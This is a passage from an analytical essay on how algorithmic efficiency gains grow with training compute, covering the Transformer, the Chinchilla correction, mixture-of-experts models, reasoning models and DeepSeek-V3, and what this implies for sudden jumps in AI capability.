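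Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, reports estimates from the paper's first version in its August 2026 article *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. The Transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 28 times as efficient at 10¹⁷. The extrapolated figure is 91 times at the amount of compute its inventors used when they introduced it in 2017. The revised paper raises the estimate at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 7.9 times.

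The two measured points imply that the edge grows about 2.2-fold with each tenfold increase in compute, so *d* is about a third. The exponents in the revised paper imply 2.1-fold for the older Transformer and 2.4-fold for the modern one. If we extend the line to smaller amounts of compute, the two designs tie at around 5 × 10¹² FLOP, which a gaming graphics card can perform in less than a tenth of a second. The Transformer was therefore ahead at any practical scale.

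The figure of 91 probably exaggerates the step that researchers took in 2017, because these experiments used a plain LSTM and researchers were by then already combining LSTMs with attention, the mechanism at the centre of the Transformer. MIT CSAIL's *From recurrent networks to GPT-4* describes a much smaller estimate from Ho and colleagues, that the Transformer was worth almost two years of algorithmic progress, or about eightfold at their rate of one doubling every eight months. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that few people have studied how LSTMs scale, so better tuning at each size might narrow the gap. However, the test may understate the gap in one respect, because its passages were only 128 tokens long and LSTMs tend to lose information from the beginning of longer ones.

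### The Chinchilla correction and the total gain

The other large scale-dependent gain came from correcting a mistake. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more text. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the budget would train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate.

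Gundlach and colleagues estimated this gain by assuming that the Chinchilla formula is right and calculating how much compute the older rule wastes. They did not train models to measure it. Their formula gives a gain of only 1.2-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.4-fold at 10²² and about 46-fold at 10²⁵. A developer that had followed the old rule up to 10²⁴ FLOP would have gained about 18-fold by switching, which is roughly a year of progress at 15-fold annual growth. Nobody had to follow the rule exactly, so the real gains were probably smaller.

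According to Forethought, the first version of the paper put the total efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 at about 21,400-fold at the historical frontier, where training runs kept growing, but at 155-fold for a developer who stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The Transformer accounts for most of even the smaller gain.

These totals vary considerably with the version of the paper and the assumed powers. For 2012 to 2023, the conference version by Gundlach and colleagues gives a 6,930-fold gain, and the revised version gives 3,360-fold. If the difference between the two powers were up to a quarter smaller or larger, with the results at 10¹⁶ FLOP unchanged, the revised figure could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The range is narrower in years, from 2.3 to 3.9 at 15-fold annual growth. In every version, the two scale-dependent changes account for about 90% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

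The finding also affects the incumbents' growth rate, *g*. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same algorithms. The efficiency of those algorithms seems to rise by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't rise when measured against other Transformers. If we estimate software progress against an old baseline, we can therefore mistake the growing advantage of one 2017 invention for a series of new inventions.

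The growth rate should be measured against the same up-to-date baseline as the edge. If software progress against that baseline were close to zero, the incumbents would gain only the fivefold a year from bigger training runs, and an edge of 100 would mean a lead of 2.9 years instead of 1.7. That case is extreme, because the sixfold estimate from Ho, Denain and colleagues comes from comparisons with recent Llama models, so the LSTM's poor scaling can't explain it.

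### A Transformer discovered years late

The table estimates what developers would have gained by switching to the Transformer at different scales if nobody had thought of it in 2017 and they had kept building larger LSTMs. All five rows are extrapolations from a line through the two measured points. The last row is almost ten orders of magnitude beyond the larger measurement, and the two measurements are only two orders of magnitude apart.

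| Largest training run at the time of discovery (FLOP) | Edge over the LSTM | Jump if incumbents grow 15-fold a year | Jump if incumbents grow fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10¹⁸ (about the scale of its introduction) | 91 | 1.7 years | 2.8 years |
| 10²⁰ | 280 | 2.1 years | 3.5 years |
| 10²² | 1,300 | 2.7 years | 4.5 years |
| 2 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | 17,000 | 3.6 years | 6.0 years |
| 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 49,000 | 4.0 years | 6.7 years |

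The last column probably fits this imaginary history better, because developers without the Transformer would have made much less software progress. On either assumption, discovering the Transformer at GPT-4's scale would have caused a jump well above Greenblatt's two-year threshold.

Each year of delay enlarges the jump by only about a fifth of a year if training compute grows fivefold a year and total effective compute grows 15-fold. Developers would have to overlook the better method for ten years after the methods tie to produce a two-year jump. If bigger training runs were their only source of progress, six years would be enough. A steeper method, with a *d* of 1, would need a little over three years at the 15-fold growth rate.

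Developers might also not have spent so much on LSTMs. A tenfold increase in compute removes about 14% of an LSTM's remaining error and about 19% of a modern Transformer's. Investors would probably have paid for smaller training runs because of these poorer returns, leaving less compute available for a Transformer invented later.

### Conflicting estimates for mixture-of-experts models

An efficiency edge that varies with scale is hard to measure, even for a method in wide use. A newer design, the *mixture-of-experts* model, is an example. It contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them, so it can store much more than an ordinary, or dense, model that does the same amount of arithmetic per token. Published estimates of its edge over dense models range from less than twofold to more than 40-fold.

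Gundlach and colleagues use a constant twofold gain, based on several earlier comparisons, and say the question needs its own study. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models and found an edge that grows as a power of compute. They predicted that a suitable design would be more than seven times as efficient as a dense model at 10²² FLOP. To test this, they trained a model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters on each token. It slightly outperformed a dense model of 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same text with over seven times the compute. This supports the predicted size of the edge at one scale, but one pair of models isn't enough to confirm how fast the edge grows.

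*Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) gives the highest estimate of the edge, a factor of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP and more than 40 beyond 10²⁵. The second figure is a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the study had 3.7 billion parameters. Even if both figures are right, this large edge grows slowly. It only doubles as compute increases 100,000-fold, whereas the Transformer's edge over the LSTM would grow almost fiftyfold.

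Some earlier studies found instead that the advantage shrank as models grew, or that dense models overtook mixture-of-experts models. Krajewski and colleagues attribute this to those experiments fixing both the amount of training and the size of each expert. One such study trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens, which was too little text for the larger models. When Krajewski and colleagues let both vary, the advantage grew with scale. The sign of *d* therefore depended on how the experiments were set up.

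A commenter on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that mixture-of-experts models need more text for each parameter they use than dense models do, so training both with the amount of text per parameter that suits a dense model underestimates the mixture-of-experts advantage. The commenter reads a January 2025 study that avoided this problem as showing a threefold advantage when one expert in eight is active and a sixfold advantage when one in 32 is. The formulas that researchers fit also differ in which quantities they include. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) considers five quantities, including the amount of text and the size of the experts, and none of the five earlier formulas it compares covers all of them.

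A method's edge may also be smaller when measured in time rather than in operations. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) varies how many of a model's experts are active. The setting with the lowest error for a given number of operations is also the slowest per operation on a cluster of 512 chips. A developer that pays for chips by the hour would therefore get a smaller edge than the one measured in operations.

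A middle estimate of around sevenfold at 10²² FLOP seems the most reasonable, because it comes from the largest set of experiments and the researchers tested their prediction. But the estimate is for a design that large companies use every day. An estimate of the edge at the frontier would be far less certain for a paradigm that exists only as a few small prototypes.

### Whether a large edge could stay hidden

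Forethought's article draws two opposing conclusions about methods whose advantage grows with compute. Such a method matters more the later it is discovered, since one that would give a threefold gain today might give a hundredfold gain once training runs are much larger. But growing compute also makes the method easier to find. A researcher with a new idea usually compares a rough version of it with an old method that others have spent years tuning. If the true edge is 3, the rough version can easily lose, but if the true edge is 1,000, a version that achieves only a tenth of it will still win by a factor of 100. The article concludes that if the Transformer were still undiscovered in 2026, even a very badly built one would obviously beat an LSTM.

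This argument is strong for methods that work in a rough form. The Transformer would have been hard to miss even in small tests, because its measured 28-fold efficiency edge appears at 10¹⁷ FLOP, which takes an H100 less than two minutes at full speed. Once someone had the idea and a working program, neither the cost of the test nor a lack of programming skill would have delayed it for long.

Forethought's argument is weaker if no rough version of a new method works. If Byrnes is right that a brain-like system would do nothing useful until it was nearly complete, researchers would have no rough version to compare, however large the finished method's edge. Growth in compute at the frontier also would not reveal a rival method if all the large computers were used for language models and the alternatives got only small experiments. The argument therefore depends on people with unusual ideas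 also having more compute each year.

We can't estimate how often methods whose advantage grows with compute appear, because there are only two clear cases in about a decade, and one of them is a better way of dividing a compute budget. Readers of *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* drew opposite conclusions from this. One thought software would improve slowly if hardware stopped growing, since the other improvements were small. Another replied that if two changes brought 91% of the progress, nobody can know what a third would do. Both could be right, since progress could be slow for years and then jump, but we can't tell from the experiments how likely a slow period or a jump is.

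### What outsiders can learn from small tests

For an outsider with a few chips, the worrying case is a method that looks ordinary at small scale. Suppose a method's advantage grows with compute as fast as the Transformer's did and reaches 225-fold at the scale of Grok 4, just enough to cause a two-year jump. By the formula, the method would only match existing ones at about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The table shows what different tests would find. Its hardware times assume H100s running at full speed, so real training runs would take longer.

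| Compute used in the test (FLOP) | Hardware needed | Result for the new method |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | One chip for 17 minutes | 3.6 times less efficient |
| 10²⁰ | One chip for 28 hours | 1.3 times more efficient |
| 6 × 10²² | 100 chips for a week | 11 times more efficient |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | A frontier training run | 225 times more efficient |

An academic group that stopped at 10¹⁸ would probably drop the idea, and one that reached 10²⁰ would see a gain no bigger than careful tuning often brings. A large developer would have enough compute to run the week-long test many times. An elevenfold gain would be among the largest it had ever found, so it would know about the coming jump well before anyone outside did.

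Something similar has happened with smaller improvements. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, gives the example of multi-query attention, a 2019 technique that reduces the memory a Transformer needs. Its inventors tested it mostly on small models, where memory was not a problem, so its benefits weren't obvious until models grew. Josephson and his co-workers also tested three improvements that help at every scale and found a combined 3.5-fold gain on a 165-million-parameter model. From other papers, they estimate that the Transformer gives a 10- to 50-fold gain or more at large scale, but their own experiments were too small to test that estimate.

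Tom Davidson has objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though only a few developers can now afford frontier-scale runs. Josephson answers that a leading developer now considers an experiment on dozens or hundreds of H100s small, while most other people can't run one that size. Both points seem right, and together they suggest that large developers will be able to predict scale-dependent gains but outsiders often won't.

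Outsiders can still learn from testing at several sizes and tracking how the ratio changes. In the table, the new method goes from 3.6 times worse to 1.3 times better as compute grows a hundredfold. That trend is a much better warning than either result alone, and a university could afford both tests. Gundlach and colleagues found the Transformer's steeper curve using eight old chips.

Extrapolating such a trend is risky, though. Kaplan and colleagues were experts at a leading developer, and their rule still went wrong at larger scales. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which found that removing poor text from the training data helps at small scale but does harm when there is enough compute. This corresponds to a negative *d* in the formula. Someone who tested only small models would wrongly recommend the technique to developers with that much compute.

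## How long a new method takes to mature and scale up

Eight old chips were enough to show that the Transformer improves faster with scale. But before a method that shows promise in small tests can reach the frontier, its inventors have to make it efficient and someone has to give it a lot of compute. The formulas for converting an edge into years assume that the whole edge exists as soon as the method works, so only a shortage of compute can delay its effect. If most of the edge comes from years of later refinement, it will reach the frontier gradually even when compute is plentiful.

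### Two views of refinement

In the discussion of *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes asked what developers do differently from 2019 to get the same results with less compute. Greenblatt replied that much of it was secret, and that nobody understood well how much methods had improved since GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. Byrnes then wrote an account, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which he revised in February 2026. He warns that he wrote it quickly and has never trained a language model.

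Byrnes treats the history of language models as a test of two views. In the first, people who take up a new idea in machine learning soon get close to the best results that the available data and hardware allow. In the second, an idea leaves room for a huge number of improvements, which together save orders of magnitude of compute but take thousands of person-years to find. He leans towards the first view, which is part of why he expects little research between an impressive new system and superintelligence.

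Christiano holds an even stronger version of the first view. In 2018 he suggested that twenty good graduate students from 1990, given 2017's computers, data and software tools and a big budget, could plausibly get near the state of the art in three years, which is only 60 person-years of work. His view fits with gradual progress if progress depends mainly on hardware and data, because both grow steadily. But it also implies that a method found late, when hardware is already plentiful, could perform close to its best almost immediately.

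Suppose a method will eventually have an efficiency edge of 1,000, can use as much compute as the incumbents from the start, and enters a field where annual growth is 15-fold. If its first version is within a factor of two of its final efficiency, the frontier jumps by 2.3 years' worth of progress. If the first version has an edge of only 10, the jump is ten months' worth, and the remaining hundredfold gain appears as a bend in the trend, spread over however many years the refinement takes.

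### Byrnes's count for language models

Byrnes estimates that the efficiency of core learning algorithms has probably improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year, excluding the Transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction. He attributes a gain of up to threefold to mixture-of-experts models, less than 1.5-fold in total to five smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and perhaps twofold to everything they left out. Multiplying these gives ninefold, though the twofold figure is a guess. The first version of his post put the total at only three- to fivefold, and he raised it after readers listed techniques he had missed.

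Byrnes counts several other kinds of progress separately, including techniques that let models handle much longer passages. The original Transformer could do this in principle, but needed so much memory that the chips would have done almost no useful arithmetic. Multi-query attention solved the memory problem but reduced quality somewhat, and later designs recovered most of the loss. Byrnes thinks these changes matter a lot but can't quantify them.

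Engineers also fit each method to the chips that run it, for example by storing numbers in fewer bits. Byrnes guesses that this work could make a careless first version 20 times more efficient, and could still make a version three times more efficient after many months of optimization. These gains are limited because a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time and a number can't take up less than one bit. A new paradigm would probably start with a careless version. At 15-fold annual growth, a 20-fold handicap equals 1.1 years of progress, so a lack of engineering alone could hide a good method for a while, and doing that engineering could then make the method seem to improve very fast.

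Data improved too, partly because developers now pay experts to write training material. Byrnes is confident that better data reduces the compute needed for a given ability, but he doesn't estimate by how much.

Byrnes's last category contains changes he doesn't consider efficiency gains, such as reasoning, training on human ratings, and the use of images and tools. One reader objected that we can measure these as efficiency gains, because a small model with them can match a larger model without them. The reader is right when we're estimating the size of a jump, because an efficiency edge includes every saving in compute, whatever its cause. Byrnes's tenfold estimate therefore covers only part of software progress, and the total must be larger.

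### The faster estimates

Byrnes's figure looks very low compared with the estimate that the compute needed to reach a given prediction error halves every eight months, or falls about 1,400-fold over seven years. He attributes most of the difference to the Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM as training runs got bigger. A commenter doubted this explanation because the data include models of many sizes from after 2018, so a statistical fit could in principle separate the effects of time and scale. In practice, the largest models were also mostly the latest, so the two effects are hard to separate.

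Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who led the work behind the eight-month figure, also finds the fastest rates hard to explain by algorithms alone. His best guess is that recent software progress has been tenfold a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of December 2024, are almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Yet the two designs don't look very different, and he suspects that better data explains much of the gap. Another of his comparisons still supports a rate well above Byrnes's 30%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 and does far better on a broad test of knowledge, which suggests gains of two- to fivefold a year.

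The other estimate that Byrnes disputes comes from Dario Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). Amodei describes software progress as a series of *compute multipliers*, improvements that let a developer reach the same performance for less money. He says every frontier company regularly finds small ones of about 1.2-fold, sometimes finds one of about twofold, and very occasionally finds one of about tenfold. He guesses that together they now come to about fourfold a year, which is equivalent to two twofold multipliers or about eight 1.2-fold ones.

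Fourfold annual progress would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years. Byrnes thinks Amodei must mean at least 3,000-fold, and finds even that absurd. But Amodei was guessing the rate for 2025, and he mentions that his team put it at 1.68-fold a year in 2020. If the rate was 1.68 for two years and then rose steadily to 4 over the next five, the seven-year total is only about 330-fold. That removes much of the apparent contradiction, although 330-fold is still far more than Byrnes's tenfold for core algorithms.

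Byrnes's other explanation is double counting. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of their maximum speed. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the figure falls to 40%. Its engineers then get it back to 60%, making the chips 1.5 times as productive, but an outsider sees more chips running at the same speed as before. Multiplying a 1.5-fold software gain by the growth in compute would count the engineers' improvement twice.

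The published speeds support this explanation. Figures that a reader collected for large training runs from 2019 to 2025 range from 30% to 55% of the maximum, with no clear upward trend. Engineers worked mostly to stop efficiency from falling as clusters grew. If an estimate of the incumbents' growth rate already measures compute by the operations a run actually performed, it should therefore not count this work as software progress.

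### What nanochat shows

Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small language model that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy designed to be cheap to train. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. According to Karpathy, training GPT-2 in 2019 took 32 of Google's TPU chips running for a week, which cost about $43,000 at $8 an hour per chip. Training nanochat takes three hours on eight H100s and costs $73. The cost of training a model at GPT-2's level therefore fell about 600-fold in seven years, halving every nine months.

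That sounds like strong support for the faster estimates, but cheaper hardware accounts for part of it. Byrnes suggests the following split:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Fitting the program to the chips | 2.5 |
| Better training data | 8 |
| All together | 600 |

The hardware factor follows from Epoch AI's estimate that a dollar buys 30% more computing each year. Byrnes guessed the other three factors and chose them to give the right total, so they show only that his account is possible. A 20-fold gain from better algorithms and a twofold gain from better data would give the same total. Someone could settle how much each contributed by training nanochat on GPT-2's original data, or GPT-2's design on the new data, and either run would be cheap.

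Byrnes has good reason to give data a large share of the credit. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages linked from Reddit, whereas nanochat is trained on much more carefully selected educational text. The tests measure reasoning and knowledge, so educational text should help a lot.

Even on his own figures, though, algorithms and data together made a 40-fold difference between the first version and the best one, equal to 1.4 years of progress at 15-fold annual growth. If a new paradigm improved by the same amount after it first worked, a large part of its edge would come later. Byrnes replies that the next paradigm won't depend on training data for its abilities, which leaves only the fivefold gain from algorithms, or about seven months of progress.

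### Whether the list of improvements is complete

The most detailed objection to Byrnes came from a reader who wrote it with the help of an AI model. The reader counted more than 40 innovations, against the six that Gundlach and colleagues had tested, and listed 15 from recent Chinese models. The list includes Muon, a newer optimiser, with an efficiency gain of about twofold by itself. One of the researchers replied that their study set out to explain progress only up to mid-2023, so the later techniques were outside its scope.

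The many techniques listed may not add up to a large gain, because techniques often overlap or fix problems that other techniques create. But Byrnes's twofold allowance for everything untested could easily be too low, since Muon alone would use it up if it really doubles efficiency.

The same reader compared three families of language models on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, reached the same scores as two families from 2023, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, with about a tenth of their compute. Nothing in Gopher's published design obviously explains this. Byrnes pointed out that DeepMind had about 20 times as much text from books, which could account for the difference, though he accepts that unpublished know-how could too. Either way, a tenfold gap between models whose published designs look similar suggests that a newcomer who understands the main idea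 of a method may still be far from getting the best results from it.

A public contest better shows how refinement proceeds when experiments cost very little. Since May 2024, programmers have competed to train the smallest version of GPT-2 to a fixed level of error as fast as possible. According to an AI-written summary that a commenter posted, training time first fell by about 43% each time the number of records doubled, and later by about 31%. The early gains came from large changes such as Muon, while later records often cut the time by only seconds.

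In this pattern, gains shrink, as the first view predicts, but continue, as the second predicts. The contest also suggests that if a new paradigm is cheap to test, researchers could get through the large early improvements quickly and at small scale, before any big company noticed. Byrnes similarly says that low training costs would allow faster experiments than language models do.

### How long a thousandfold improvement would take

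Greenblatt's example of an early AI that needs a thousand times a human lifetime's compute belongs to the second view. In the discussion of *Foom & Doom 1*, he adds that this AI would already be better than people at some tasks. Progress then depends on how fast researchers can close the gap in compute. He accepts that they might suddenly understand how the brain works and find that the rest follows easily, but he thinks this unlikely, especially before AI can automate AI research.

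| Basis for the rate of improvement | Gain per year | Time to improve 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, core algorithms only | 1.3-fold | About 25 years |
| Byrnes's split of nanochat, algorithms and data | 1.7-fold | 13 years |
| Required compute halves every eight months | 2.8-fold | 7 years |
| Amodei's guess for 2025 | 4-fold | 5 years |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10-fold | 3 years |

Byrnes's low figure implies that a thousandfold gap would take decades to close, but it doesn't necessarily support Greenblatt. Progress could be slow because improvements are hard to find or because few are left. Byrnes favors the second explanation. If language models were already close to the best that their approach allows, thousands of researchers would find little, and progress would be as slow as his figure indicates. Greenblatt's account requires a large gap at the start, and the speed at which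 Transformers improved after 2018 doesn't show how large the gap will be for another method.

The initial gap therefore matters more than the yearly rate, and we have little evidence about its size. GPT-2 was perhaps 40-fold less efficient than the best methods seven years later, and that figure depends on Byrnes's rough split. A 1,000-fold starting gap would be much larger, though a paradigm that researchers had only just got working might well have one. If the gap is closer to 5-fold or 40-fold, most of a thousandfold edge could be in place at the start, and only a shortage of compute would prevent a jump.

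### Reasoning models as a test of the scale-up

Reasoning models are the best recent example of how fast developers can give a new method more compute. Developers make them by taking an ordinary language model and adding a stage of *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. OpenAI released its first, o1-preview, in September 2024, the full o1 in December, and o3 in April 2025.

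In January 2025, Amodei wrote that every company was still spending little on the new stage, and that raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains. He put the total cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's best models at the time, at a few tens of millions of dollars. A $100,000 stage therefore started at roughly 1/300 of the total training cost.

According to Epoch AI's 2025 analysis, OpenAI used about ten times as much compute to train o3 to reason as it had used for o1, and the two models were released four months apart. At that rate, a training stage that starts at 1/300 of the compute of a full training run catches up in about ten months. Growth that fast, a thousandfold a year, couldn't last long, because one stage of training can't use more compute than a company has. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the whole run, its compute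 can grow only as fast as that of the full runs, about fivefold a year. Epoch AI expected developers to reach that limit within a year or so.

Reasoning had a large effect on the frontier, but the effect was spread out. The record on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rose from 130.0 in June 2024 to 142.7 in December, in steps of about 6 points. On the recent trend of about 15 points a year, one step equals five months of progress and the whole rise equals ten. But that trend already includes the effect of reasoning, so it is the wrong baseline for judging whether reasoning caused a jump. At 6 points a year, the rate for models that don't reason, one step equals about a year of progress and the whole rise about two years.

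Someone who had seen only the June and December models would have concluded that the frontier was 1.6 years ahead of the older trend, fairly close to Greenblatt's threshold for a jump. But other models came out in between, none of the releases advanced the frontier by close to two years, and progress continued at the faster rate. This was a bend in the trend that began with unusually large steps, if we apply the rule that a second surprising result in a row signals a new trend.

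The formula for the speed of the frontier gives a similar result but overestimates the speedup. With a starting share of 1/300 and a scale-up period of ten months, it predicts that the frontier would move about 3.5 times as fast as before. The index rose a little more than twice as fast. One likely reason for the difference is that reinforcement learning helped mainly with mathematics, programming and similar tasks where a computer can check the answer, while the index covers a wider range of tasks.

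A ten-month scale-up is much shorter than the two years in the earlier worked cases and shows how quickly incumbents can act when a method clearly works. But these incumbents had advantages that a new paradigm might lack. Reasoning training started from finished language models, so developers didn't have to teach them language again, and they could use the same chips and staff. A brain-like method that starts from random connections would benefit from the existing chips, but perhaps not much from the existing models or staff.

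The method did not stay secret either. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model about as good as o1. Amodei thinks that turning DeepSeek-V3 into R1 was probably very cheap, and that several companies could do the same because everyone was still early in scaling up the method. He expected this to end as companies spent more. A small newcomer therefore has its best chance of matching the leaders in the first months after a method appears, before scale matters much.

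### DeepSeek-V3 and the choice of comparison

DeepSeek-V3 attracted attention because it seemed to show a sudden gain in efficiency. Josephson reports that its final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, took about 11 times as many, 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s. This ratio understates the difference if the H800 is the weaker chip. Josephson attributes the saving to a mixture-of-experts design, a form of attention that needs less memory, and lower-precision arithmetic.

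Llama 3.1 405B was a poor guide to the best methods available when DeepSeek-V3 came out, because it is a dense model and mixture-of-experts models were already known to be more efficient by 2024. Compared with Llama, DeepSeek-V3 looks about six times better than the trend predicts, if efficiency normally improves fourfold a year and so should have improved 1.8-fold in the five months between the two models.

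Amodei instead compares DeepSeek-V3 with his own company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and finds nothing unusual. By his count, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 9 to 12 months old, so a similar model should have cost a third or a quarter as much to train. He judges DeepSeek-V3 to be somewhat worse, by about a factor of two in compute, so it would normally have cost about an eighth as much. DeepSeek puts the cost of its final training run at about $6 million. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $20 million to $50 million, DeepSeek-V3 cost between a third and an eighth as much, which is at best in line with the trend.

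Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek, was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China, and didn't give Claude's exact cost. But Claude is still a better comparison than Llama for judging a jump. Even the 11-fold gain over Llama would have equaled only eleven months of progress at 15-fold annual growth. DeepSeek-V3 also didn't advance the frontier, since it only came close to models that already existed.

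The $6 million also doesn't show how much DeepSeek could have spent. Gregory C. Allen explained in testimony to the science committee of the US House of Representatives that the figure covers only the final, successful run, at $2 per chip-hour, and leaves out hundreds of earlier experiments. Amodei cites reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion. He guesses that the largest American companies had two to three times as many.

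If the reports are right, all those chips together could have finished the run in a little over two days, and in a hundred days they could have done 43 times as much computation. DeepSeek also needed them for experiments and for serving customers, but a company like this can scale up a promising method several times over without buying more chips. To estimate how suddenly a newcomer could reach the frontier, we should look at all its computers and how many it could free for a larger run, because the run it has just announced may have used only a small part of them.

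### What companies with other methods can afford

Several companies were founded recently to pursue methods other than today's language models. AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun started after leaving Meta, works on systems that learn to predict how the world behaves. Ineffable Intelligence, under David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, relies on reinforcement learning from a system's own experience. Flapping Airplanes aims to train models on far less data. According to press reports, AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence each raised roughly $1 billion in their first large funding rounds in 2026, and Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million in its first.

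These sums give a rough starting share. At the price in Greenblatt's discussion with Byrnes, $200,000 for 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of Flapping Airplanes' money would buy a run of 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a little more than GPT-4 used. But if the incumbents' training runs have grown fivefold a year since Grok 4 appeared in July 2025, the largest in October 2026 uses about 3.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The table compares different budgets with a run of that size, again assuming 15-fold annual growth for the incumbents.

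| Money for one training run | Compute (FLOP) | Starting share | Edge needed to match the frontier | Edge needed for an immediate two-year jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 3 × 10²³ | 1/12,500 | 12,500 | 2.8 million |
| $18 million (a tenth of $180 million) | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 1/140 | 140 | 31,000 |
| $100 million (a tenth of $1 billion) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 1/25 | 25 | 5,600 |
| $1 billion | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 1/2.5 | 2.5 | 560 |

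A tenth may be too high. DeepSeek's final run cost well under 1% of the reported value of its chips, and a company still looking for the right method needs most of its compute for experiments. But a company with striking results could raise more money or sell itself to an incumbent, which might increase its share to nearly 1 within months.

These companies are much better placed to cause a jump than the team with a few chips in Byrnes's scenario. With a 1,000-fold efficiency edge, a $100 million run would have 40 times the incumbents' effective compute and would move the frontier forward by 1.4 years, a little short of the two-year threshold. The same edge would produce a nine-month jump on an $18 million run and no jump on a $200,000 run.

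### Why the order of the two delays matters

Whether researchers refine a method before or after they scale it up also affects how sudden the change looks. Suppose a new method starts out as efficient as the incumbents' method, but its inventors have a thousandth of the incumbents' compute. Making the new method 1,000 times as efficient as the incumbents' takes three years of research, and giving it as much compute as they have takes one year. Meanwhile, the incumbents improve by a factor of about 16 each year.

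If the inventors do the research first, the method catches up with the frontier after three years. The scale-up then adds three extra orders of magnitude in one year, and the frontier moves 3.5 times as fast as before. If they scale up first, the method catches up after one year, and the research then adds one order of magnitude a year for three years. The frontier then moves only 1.8 times as fast as before, and people have three years instead of one to see what is coming. In both cases the method ends up with a lead of two and a half years.

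Funding and the cost of experiments will largely determine whether developers scale up a new method early or refine it at small scale first. Incumbents scaled up reasoning models while still improving them because the first small runs already produced something they could sell. If a method is cheap to test but has not produced anything to sell, developers will probably refine it first, since nobody will pay for a huge run and they can make progress without one. Greenblatt adds that a large scale-up could itself take a long time if the method needs more computing power than existing language-model data centres can supply, because making new chips is much slower than reassigning existing ones. A company with a billion dollars and patient investors could choose either order, but a team with ten H100s would have to refine its method first. If that team succeeded, the frontier would then move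 faster and with less warning.

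## What an advantage in data is worth in compute

Flapping Airplanes aims to save data, whereas an efficiency edge is measured only in compute. Whether its success would move the frontier depends on whether data or compute is limiting language models. If compute is scarce, learning more from each example saves compute proportionally. If data is scarce, a data-efficient method may reach capability levels that the old method couldn't reach with any amount of compute.

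### When compute is the limit

The scaling law that DeepMind's researchers fitted in their work on Chinchilla gives a language model's prediction error, or *loss*:

> loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of tokens of training text, and *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of text. Researchers find the other constants by experiment. Training takes about 6*ND* operations, because each token needs roughly six operations per parameter.

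Suppose a new method learns as much from one token as the old method learns from *m* tokens, so its *D* tokens count as *mD* in the formula. It can then reach any given loss with a model of the same size and 1/*m* of the text, which takes 1/*m* of the compute. Changing the balance between model size and text wouldn't reduce compute further, because the combination that needs the least compute for the old method still needs the least once its text is divided by *m*. The efficiency edge is therefore exactly *m* at every scale.

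This assumes that both methods do the same amount of arithmetic on each token. If the new method does *c* times as much, perhaps because it rereads the text many times, the edge is *m*/*c*.

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). That comes to 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. A method with an *m* of 100 would need 14 billion tokens to match it. The table shows how much the compute per token matters.

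| Arithmetic per token, relative to the old method (*c*) | Compute to match Chinchilla (FLOP) | Efficiency edge | Worth at 15-fold annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 × 10²¹ | 100 | 1.7 years |
| 20 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 5 | 7 months |
| 100 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1 | Nothing |
| 1,000 | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 1/10 | 10 months behind |

In the first row, a developer could instead use Chinchilla's whole compute budget to train a 700-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens. The old method would need 14 trillion tokens and 100 times the compute to match that model. In the third row, the developer has saved 99% of the data but no compute. So when a company announces how little data its model needed, we also need to know how much compute it used.

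### When data is the limit

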